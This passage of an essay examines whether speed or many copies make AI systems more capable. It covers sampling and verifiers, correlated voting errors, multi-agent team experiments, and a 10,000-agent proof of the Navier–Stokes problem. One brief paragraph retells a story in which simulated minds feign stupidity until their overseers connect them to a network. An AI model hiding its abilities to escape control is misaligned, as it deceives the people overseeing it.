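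More thinking also leaves some mistakes uncorrected. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two programs trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The first tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It won every game when KataGo did no searching, but could not exploit it at 32 searches per move. The second built a circular pattern of stones and still won games when KataGo made 8,192 searches per move.

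Chess also lets us compare speed directly with parallel work. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that eight times as much time added 218 points, while eight processor threads running in parallel for the original time added 179. The difference is small because the threads can explore different moves. A task whose steps depend on one another would gain much less from the extra threads.

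### Finishing sooner and reacting first

Chess players take turns, so their ratings measure how good a decision they can reach in the time available. Elsewhere, a fast thinker may also gain from the timing of an action. Finishing sooner can help whatever anyone else is doing. A vaccine that arrives in March saves people who would have died waiting for it until June, and every day sooner counts. Acting before a particular opponent can respond also helps, and even a tiny lead may be enough. On a stock exchange that fills orders at the same price in order of arrival, the first buyer to notice an underpriced share gets it, and a buyer a millisecond later may get nothing.

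Reacting first decides a contest if the action takes something that only one side can have, or removes the opponent's means of responding. The side that thinks faster must also be able to act quickly, because Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose each side needs one hour to notice a change, four to decide what to do and three to do it. If one side could decide instantly, it would finish in four hours instead of eight, an hour before the other side had decided what to do. If acting took three weeks instead of three hours, the same four-hour lead would seldom matter, and the opponent would have plenty of time to see the action coming.

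Reaching a decision sooner gives no advantage over an opponent who loses nothing by waiting. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, so someone who answers in a second only lets the other player start thinking earlier. A company that prepares a sealed bid in an hour still has to wait until the bids are opened. Rules can also remove the advantage of being first. If an exchange collected orders for a tenth of a second and then executed them together at one price, a lead of a millisecond would usually make no difference.

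A slow side can do its thinking in advance, as the retailer does in the shoplifting example from *Superintelligence 5*. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current faster than any person could decide to, because an engineer made the decision years before. But prepared responses only cover situations that somebody foresaw. A faster opponent can look for others, and the slower side then has to deliberate in full about each one.

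Speed also helps when it is better to act last. In an online auction with a fixed closing time, a fast bidder can watch the others until the final second, then bid when they no longer have time to respond.

The aliens in *That Alien Message* could have waited to connect the simulation to their network, since they had no deadline. Without the connection, the humans could have kept improving their plans but could not have carried them out. The humans understood this and pretended to be stupid until they were connected.

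## What do more copies buy in theory?

Extra copies of a mind can work on a problem in three ways. Every copy can attempt the whole problem in the hope that one succeeds, the copies can all answer and then vote, or they can divide the work. A single fast mind could do any of these in turn, as Grace argued, but copies are usually cheaper.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

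1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

When *p* is 1 in 100, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. When *p* is 1 in a million, a hundred attempts give a 0.01% chance, and reaching 50% takes about 690,000 attempts. So copies can make up for a small lack of ability much more easily than for a large one. If the model cannot produce the necessary idea at all, *p* is zero and no number of copies will help.

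The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using the average *p* for a whole set of problems greatly overestimates how many will be solved. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, succeeded in 0.02% of single attempts at competitive programming problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them, but they solved 7.1%. Most of the successes must have come from a few easier problems, while the rest were much harder than the average suggested. Some older models solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

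Coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the right attempt. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, but they don't show which option is right. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, solves this problem. Using software tests to check the results, Brown and colleagues raised one model's success rate at fixing real software faults from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On mathematical word problems, they compared coverage with two ways of choosing an answer without a verifier: taking the most common answer, or using a second model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the better of the two methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) accordingly treats coverage and the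 ability to recognise a good answer as separate resources, and more attempts increase only coverage.

Most verifiers make mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *f* the chance that it is wrong but passes the check, and suppose that right answers always pass. If someone keeps trying until an attempt passes, the probability that the passing answer is right is *p*/(*p* + *f*), however many attempts it takes. If *p* is 1 in 100 and *f* is 1 in 1,000, that probability is 91%. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* stays the same, it is 9%, so a check that is good enough for an able model can be nearly useless for a weak one.

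Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took short programs that had passed basic tests and ran more thorough tests on them. The weaker the model, the more often its programs turned out to be wrong. When they penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. This limit does not apply when a proof checker tests the answers, because it does not accept false proofs.

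### Voting

Voting does not require a verifier, and the classic argument for it is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

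If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a vote among 101 is right only 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it is the most common, even without a majority. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can do well with a verifier and a few hundred copies, but a vote among those copies will fail unless their wrong answers are very widely scattered.

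Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. Copies of one model also share their weights and training, so they can make the same mistake without communicating.

Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. For *n* voters, correlation multiplies the variance of the share of correct votes by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group's vote is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

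effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. At *r* = 0.2, 101 copies count as about five, and so would a million, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. By an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 101 such voters, each right 60% of the time, would together be right about 67% of the time instead of 98%.

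The effective number is only a rough guide to accuracy, because accuracy also depends on which questions the copies tend to get wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which common causes push the typical voter's chance of being right below one half. Suppose copies are right 70% of the time on ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on trick questions, which make up a fifth of the total. A very large vote will get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trick question wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. If the copies were right more than half the time on every kind of question, the vote's accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew, despite the correlation.

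Models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same sort could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's score and what independent judges would have scored.

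*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for fifteen models on a multiple-choice test. A majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer.

Organisers of a vote can still limit the damage from shared errors by changing the number of votes needed for approval. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They chose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake was and how errors coincided. This reduced losses by about 16% compared with simple majority voting, though it did not make the voters better informed.

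### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors limit a group, replacing some of its strongest members with weaker but less similar ones might help. The best-known argument for this is in Lu Hong and Scott Page's paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which combined a simulation with a theorem that Page later named "diversity trumps ability".

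In the simulation, the problem is to find a high value on a ring of 2,000 positions with random values. Each problem solver is a short program with three step lengths, such as 1, 11 and 4. It checks the values that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can improve the result.

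In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues ran a version of the simulation 1,000 times with groups of nine. Randomly chosen groups beat groups of the nine best individuals in 97.6% of the runs, averaging 94.8 out of 100 against 92.5. The best individuals tended to be nearly alike. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so a position that stopped one of them would usually stop most of the others.

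The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem has almost no content. It assumes that every problem solver sometimes gets stuck, that the full set working together never does, and that many copies of one solver do no better than one. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the full set beats any number of copies of its best member. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers and a die that picks one on each throw. Fifty throws will probably pick each solver at least once. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it. The group picked by fifty throws wins because it contains all six solvers, including the best.

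Thompson also found that the original theorem was false without the added condition that no two positions have the same value. When she repeated the simulation, groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the simulation demonstrated the usefulness of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. A later critique, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, from different assumptions.

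One of Thompson's objections is weaker for AI than for people. She points out that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't clone job applicants by the thousand. AI developers, however, can make thousands of copies of a model. She adds that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Copies of a language model fall somewhere between the two. They normally choose their words partly at random, so ten attempts will differ, and a coordinator can assign each copy a different wall. It is therefore too pessimistic to assume that extra copies of a language model add nothing.

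The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. When Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother, so that neighbouring positions had similar values, the groups of best performers won. Success on one smooth ring also better predicted success on another, making it more like real expertise. Random groups won again when the solvers could draw on a wider range of step lengths, and mixed groups did well when all the members searched at once. In *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023) let members misunderstand one another, with less similar members doing so more often. Diverse groups still tended to win, but how much they gained depended on how the group organised its search. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence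 of when it does.

### Dividing the work

Copies can divide a task among themselves to avoid the duplicated work of repeated attempts and votes. A thousand copies can each examine a different file, molecule or legal precedent. The longest chain of dependent steps still sets a minimum time, as it did for the human teams compared with a fast mind. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, gave the standard example in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): bearing a child takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought many software tasks were similar because debugging is sequential.

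Even work that can be divided requires communication. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. According to the Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, the benefit of dividing work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the cost of coordinating them and merging their work grows with the square of that number.

Suppose that a project contains 10,000 hours of perfectly divisible work, and that every pair of workers must also spend one hour talking. The project then takes

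10,000/*n* + (*n* − 1) hours

A hundred workers finish fastest, in 199 hours. Ten need 1,009 hours, and so do a thousand, because the thousand spend nearly all their time talking.

Brooks's law is the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is partly because a larger team needs more conversations, and partly because newcomers must learn the technology, the goals and the plan, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be working. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers who arrive early, or who need little explanation, may well speed up a project.

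Hierarchy reduces the number of conversations. If every manager has ten direct subordinates, an organisation with one head and three levels below has 1,111 members and 616,605 possible pairs of members, but only 1,110 reporting links. However, a message between two ordinary workers in different branches may have to pass through five other people. If each of them leaves out a tenth of the important information, about 40% of it is lost on the way. Hierarchy therefore works best when the planners have divided the project so that most of the necessary exchanges take place within small teams. Adding more workers does not provide the good judgement needed to find such a division.

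### How AI copies differ from people

Copying an AI avoids some of these problems. If an agent is halfway through a project, its owner can duplicate it with everything in its working memory, so the new copy can start work without colleagues having to train it. This removes one of the two main reasons for Brooks's law. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe agents that split into copies, give the copies separate subtasks and then recombine the results. They imagine the copies splitting again whenever a subtask proves too hard.

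Combining the copies' work is harder than dividing it among them. Two copies that have worked separately for a day have the same weights but have seen different things, and each must take in the other's findings before it can use them. They could exchange their exact working state instead of a summary to avoid losing information, but the recipient would still need memory and computing time to use it. If a thousand copies each write a page an hour, a copy that reads everything must read a thousand pages an hour.

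Faster communication also raises the best team size, but less than proportionally. In the 10,000-hour project, if communication took a hundredth of the time, the best team would grow only tenfold, from a hundred copies to a thousand, and would finish in about 20 hours.

Copies can also have identical aims, as in Bostrom's copy clans, whereas someone managing people has to allow for their ambition, boredom and preference for other work. But the copies' instructions must still be compatible. Two copies told to improve different parts of a program can undo each other's changes even when both are following their instructions.

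The disadvantage of copies is that they share blind spots. A human reviewer is useful partly because their education and experience differ from their colleague's. A second copy of the same model may catch careless slips, which vary between attempts, but it is likely to miss an error that both copies learned in training. Opponents can exploit such errors. The circular pattern of stones that defeated KataGo exposed a weakness in the program itself, so a thousand copies voting on each move could have lost to it too.

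### The case for diverse AI groups

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that deep intellectual breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from any single superintelligent one. A diverse group would explore more hypotheses and be slower to settle on a wrong answer, and some agents could take risks while others checked the evidence carefully. One of the paper's examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers accepted that acid was to blame. A few kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, and in the 1980s it proved correct.

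The philosophers do not think a model can get these benefits by criticising itself, because its imagined critics would share the gaps in its training. They propose getting variety from more random outputs, from different roles assigned by instructions, and from different training data or designs, which they consider the deepest source. They would also keep some groups apart, so that a cautious manager could not stop an unlikely idea too early. They expect disagreement to cause fewer problems in AI groups than in human ones, since differences in training don't cause personal friction.

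This case rests partly on Hong and Page's theorem, which Singer and Garzino Demo cite as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts, but Thompson's criticism undermines most of that proof. The historical examples are better evidence, but they concern human researchers, who cannot be copied or restarted. A developer could assign a hundred copies of one model to the bacterial hypothesis and forbid them to give up. Work on the hypothesis would then continue without any diversity, though only if the model or its developer had thought of it first.

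Voting experiments also count against simple versions of the proposal. Kohli's judges came from different companies and still made largely the same mistakes. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested assigned strategies on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and a vote. When all eight attempts used the same instructions, the average score was 39.3. An equal mix of four strategies scored 38, a difference well within the variation between runs, while a smaller model with the same number of attempts averaged 31.0. Nitarach attributes the failure partly to the attempts' errors already being uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But the formula used for this estimate gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any split vote among *N* attempts, so it cannot measure the real correlation. A simpler explanation, that the three alternative strategies were weaker, is better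 supported because each scored below the original when used alone.

These experiments tested whether groups could agree on a right answer, but a breakthrough needs only one member to find something that the others can recognise as right. In the Colombian law test, a vote among the fifteen models scored lower than the best model alone, but between them the models found right answers that the best one had missed. Some of those must have been lucky guesses, and a fairer comparison would have given the best model fifteen attempts too. Still, where a good verifier exists, weaker members can add discoveries without having to win a vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of computing among more attempts, different models and better checking.

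A single model may also provide more variety than its critics allow. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models produce debates between different perspectives within a single chain of thought, and that strengthening these debates improves accuracy on hard problems. They take this as support for building societies of agents, but it could equally mean that one strong model can do some of a society's work. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts the whole analogy with human society. He notes that groups can also become more stupid together, and nobody yet knows whether collective intelligence or collective stupidity will prevail among AI agents.

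The most direct test would give two groups of models the same unsolved problems, computing budget and verifier. One group would be copies of the strongest available model, and the other would be differently built models. If the copies solved at least as many problems as the mixed group, that would be strong evidence against Singer and Garzino Demo. The mixed group may become harder to assemble. Studies cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that more capable language models make more closely correlated errors.

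## How well do teams of AI agents work in practice?

Agents use tools over many steps, whereas voting tests such as Kohli's give each model a question and no tools. An early mistake by an agent can therefore spoil everything after it, and agents working at the same time can lose track of what the others have changed. Results for agent teams are also easy to misread, because a team of four that beats one agent has often used about four times as much computing. The single agent might have done just as well with that much, so the most informative experiments give both the same amount.

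### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to one another. The researchers tested these structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. All had the same instructions and tools, and about the same computing budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

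| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On web research and office tasks, decentralised teams did best, with gains of 9% and 6%. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

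The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. A single agent had to look through news, company filings and other sources in turn, and did not cover enough of them. In a centralised team, one agent read news and regulations, another read the filings, a third studied the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The Minecraft tasks could not be usefully divided among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in the right pattern and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

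Theory predicts that extra agents will not help when steps depend on one another, but it does not predict that they will make results worse. They did so here because the token budget was fixed. A centralised team took an average of 27.7 turns and a single agent took 7.2, so the same 4,800 tokens gave the team about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670. A developer with spare computing power could give the team a larger budget, which might reduce the loss.

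Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread, using the records of each run to estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, centralised teams scored 4.4 and independent teams 17.2. But teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the structures, the spread of errors no longer predicted performance.

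Checking prevented some mistakes. In 8.3% of cases, agents in centralised teams forgot facts they had already established, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. But the independent teams' results do not count against running many copies with a good verifier, because nothing in those teams picked out the best answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results broadly fit this threshold, though the centralised team did 19% worse than the single agent on command-line work, where the single agent was well below the threshold, and the decentralised team did better on office tasks, where the single agent was well above it. The evidence is thin because the study covers only six kinds of task. The threshold term in their statistical model was no longer significant when they allowed for the similarity of results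 within each kind of task. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old by the standards of late 2026. If the threshold is real, teams of newer models will add less on these tasks, but people will also give newer models harder ones.

The researchers also tested 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. Centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. This small gain offers little support for Singer and Garzino Demo's case for diverse groups, although their argument concerns open research problems rather than searches for a known answer.

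### One long line of thought or several short ones?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more strictly by counting only thinking tokens, the ones a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. Their questions, such as where the director of a particular film went to school, required several linked facts. They tested four models, alone and in five kinds of team, with budgets of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question. Debating teams were the most consistently strong kind. Ensembles, in which agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer, needed a large budget to do well.

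| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because that is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average accuracy, but it stops improving at around 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, and the teams nearly catch up at the largest budgets. The agents did not have to use their whole budget. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash visibly used about 260 per question on its own and about 530 in a team whose members worked one after another. The single agent was therefore more accurate with about half as much thinking, but it is unknown how accurate it would have been if it had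 used as much as the team.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C* for one another. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader would always prefer the full material.

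Real models are not ideal readers, and the theorem does not account for how much work it takes to extract the answer. In mathematics, the statement of a problem already determines its answer, so no message could add information in this sense, but a message that proves a useful lemma may still save its reader a week. The theorem also does not help when a task involves more documents than one agent can take in.

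Tran and Kiela damaged the text to see what happens when a single agent has trouble reading it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team. At 70%, the team did clearly better, apparently because working in separate steps helped it filter out the random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not remove it.

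The single agent and the team also made different mistakes. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 389 right alone and 337 right in the team, but only 265 right both ways. Someone who ran both and could always recognise the right answer would have got 461, which is 72 more than the single agent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes led the team to a wrong one. A second attempt by the single agent would also have found some new right answers, so not all of the extra 72 are due to teamwork.

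### How teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined the records of failed teams. According to the summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they studied seven popular systems for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks and found that the teams were often hardly better than single agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from how people had set up the team, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% were misunderstandings between agents, which made conflicting assumptions or did not share information. In the rest, the team accepted bad work or stopped too early. Better instructions alone did not fix these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records, sorted into the same 14 kinds.

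In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. The discussions failed more often because agents didn't correct a mistake or settled on the wrong answer than because of mistakes in the first round. Many failures began just after the agents first saw one another's replies, when they agreed too soon or dropped a right answer that only a minority had given.

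Discussion can therefore reduce the independence that makes a vote useful. But Pitre and colleagues looked only at failed discussions, so we can't tell from their figures how often discussion turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### Adding more agents

In most experiments, the benefit of adding agents levels off early. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine on web research. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), going from four agents to nine raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for one small model and 1.8 for another.

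Copies of a model do better when they can share their findings with little overhead. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of one model to a shared store of notes and gave them 100 difficult web searches. The average copy's performance improved until the team had about five copies, when each was taking in as much from the store as it could use. Each copy also needed fewer searches of its own as the team grew. The team's final answer kept improving as copies were added, under every method used to select it, because the copies continued to explore in different directions.

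Token use does not always rise in proportion to the number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for teams of one, four and 16 copies of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, 16 agents produced only four to five times as many tokens as one when writing a working attack on a known software flaw, and six to 12 times as many when doing difficult web searches. Three team sizes are too few to establish how success depends on the number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building software used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it produced better software or finished sooner.

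Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns their teams took grew faster than the number of agents. From the curve they fitted, a team of ten would need about 157 turns. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then allow about 30 tokens per turn, or roughly two sentences. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. This conclusion depends on the budget being small, however, and in September 2026 OpenAI ran a team with a budget millions of times larger.

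### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on several easier questions. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Two official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem require a proof that the fluid's flow always stays smooth, and two require a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave these versions to separate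 groups, so some agents were trying to prove what others were trying to disprove.

One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in these equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

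The winning group had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof about 88 hours after the effort began. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

If 10,000 agents did all of that work, each produced an average of about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. A group of 10,000 contains almost 50 million pairs, so unless most messages went to many agents at once, the great majority of pairs never communicated. The group seems to have avoided the communication overhead that Brooks warned about by talking relatively little. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens per second over the 88 hours. One copy working at that pace would have needed about a hundred years to match the whole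 group's output.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price. Many governments and companies could afford that, but they could not have bought the model.

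### Numbers or a better model?

The team in this case was hundreds of times larger than those in published experiments, and the model was, in OpenAI's words, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Together these were enough to produce the proof, but the result cannot show whether 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded, or whether a hundred copies of the new model would have.

The Euler run used about a hundredth as many agents, but it does not settle this. OpenAI chose the Euler problem because it expected it to be easier than Navier–Stokes, and the agents on Navier–Stokes started with the Euler solution. OpenAI has not described an attempt on Navier–Stokes by a small team or a single agent. The successful Navier–Stokes run is also hard to interpret because the model changed part-way through, and the proof might have depended on the newer version.

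People also chose the problems, moved the agents, asked for variety and decided when the groups should exchange ideas. The rumours also suggested that problems of this kind were within reach. They turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem together. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler solution did not. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the pair's method after learning of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

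Separating the causes would require more runs with the same people and the same hints. GPT-6 Astra would have to attempt the problem with 10,000 agents, and the new model with one agent, with 100, and with 10,000 that could not send messages. The run without messages is needed to tell how much the agents gained from exchanging ideas and how much from more total thinking.

The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed the Navier–Stokes run and its implications for automated AI research in an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. Xu Chao's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* ("88 hours equal 4,000 years of one person's thinking"), a Chinese report of the interview, quotes him as saying that using many agents contributed at most 10% to the run's success. He said the use of many agents was eye-catching and might get too much of the credit, and that the main reason for the success was a general and very strong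 model.

Brown's opinion deserves weight because he works at the company that produced the proof, but it is unclear what the 10% is a share of. It can't be a share of the time saved, because one agent would have needed about a century to do as much thinking. He may mean that a better model adds far more to the chance of success than better teamwork does. Even then, the shares need not add up to 100%. If neither one copy of the new model nor 10,000 copies of an old one could have found the proof in a week, the effort would have failed without either advantage.

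According to Xu, Brown also made the more modest case that teams are valuable because they can do more thinking in parallel. He accepts that duplicated work and lost information keep them from speeding up in proportion to their size. He added that the agents could divide up the work, check one another and form hierarchies without being told how.

### Do more agents only buy speed?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, concludes from the experiments that more agents can solve many problems faster but add much less to intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that this gain in intelligence shrinks very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He is answering forecasts in which millions of AI researchers set off runaway progress in AI. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could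 make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide those problems up.

The team experiments mostly support his view of small groups, as accuracy levelled off at between five and nine agents. His figures on OpenAI researchers are less relevant. He notes that each researcher's token use rose to 124 times its earlier level, while the number of experiments each one ran rose by only 60%. A shortage of computers for the experiments could explain that gap, and it would limit one brilliant agent as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

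Naam's projections also go far beyond the evidence. He extends the curves to a billion agents, and says himself that there is less data than he would like. The experiments with controlled budgets used models from 2025 and tasks much shorter than Navier–Stokes, which needed billions of tokens. A large team has little to do on a question that one agent can answer in a few hundred tokens.

Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is also less clear when there is a deadline. If one copy of OpenAI's model could have found the proof in a century, then the 10,000 copies added only speed, and in Naam's terms the group was no more intelligent than one copy. But a rival with a single copy would not have had the proof that week, or soon enough to matter to the people involved.

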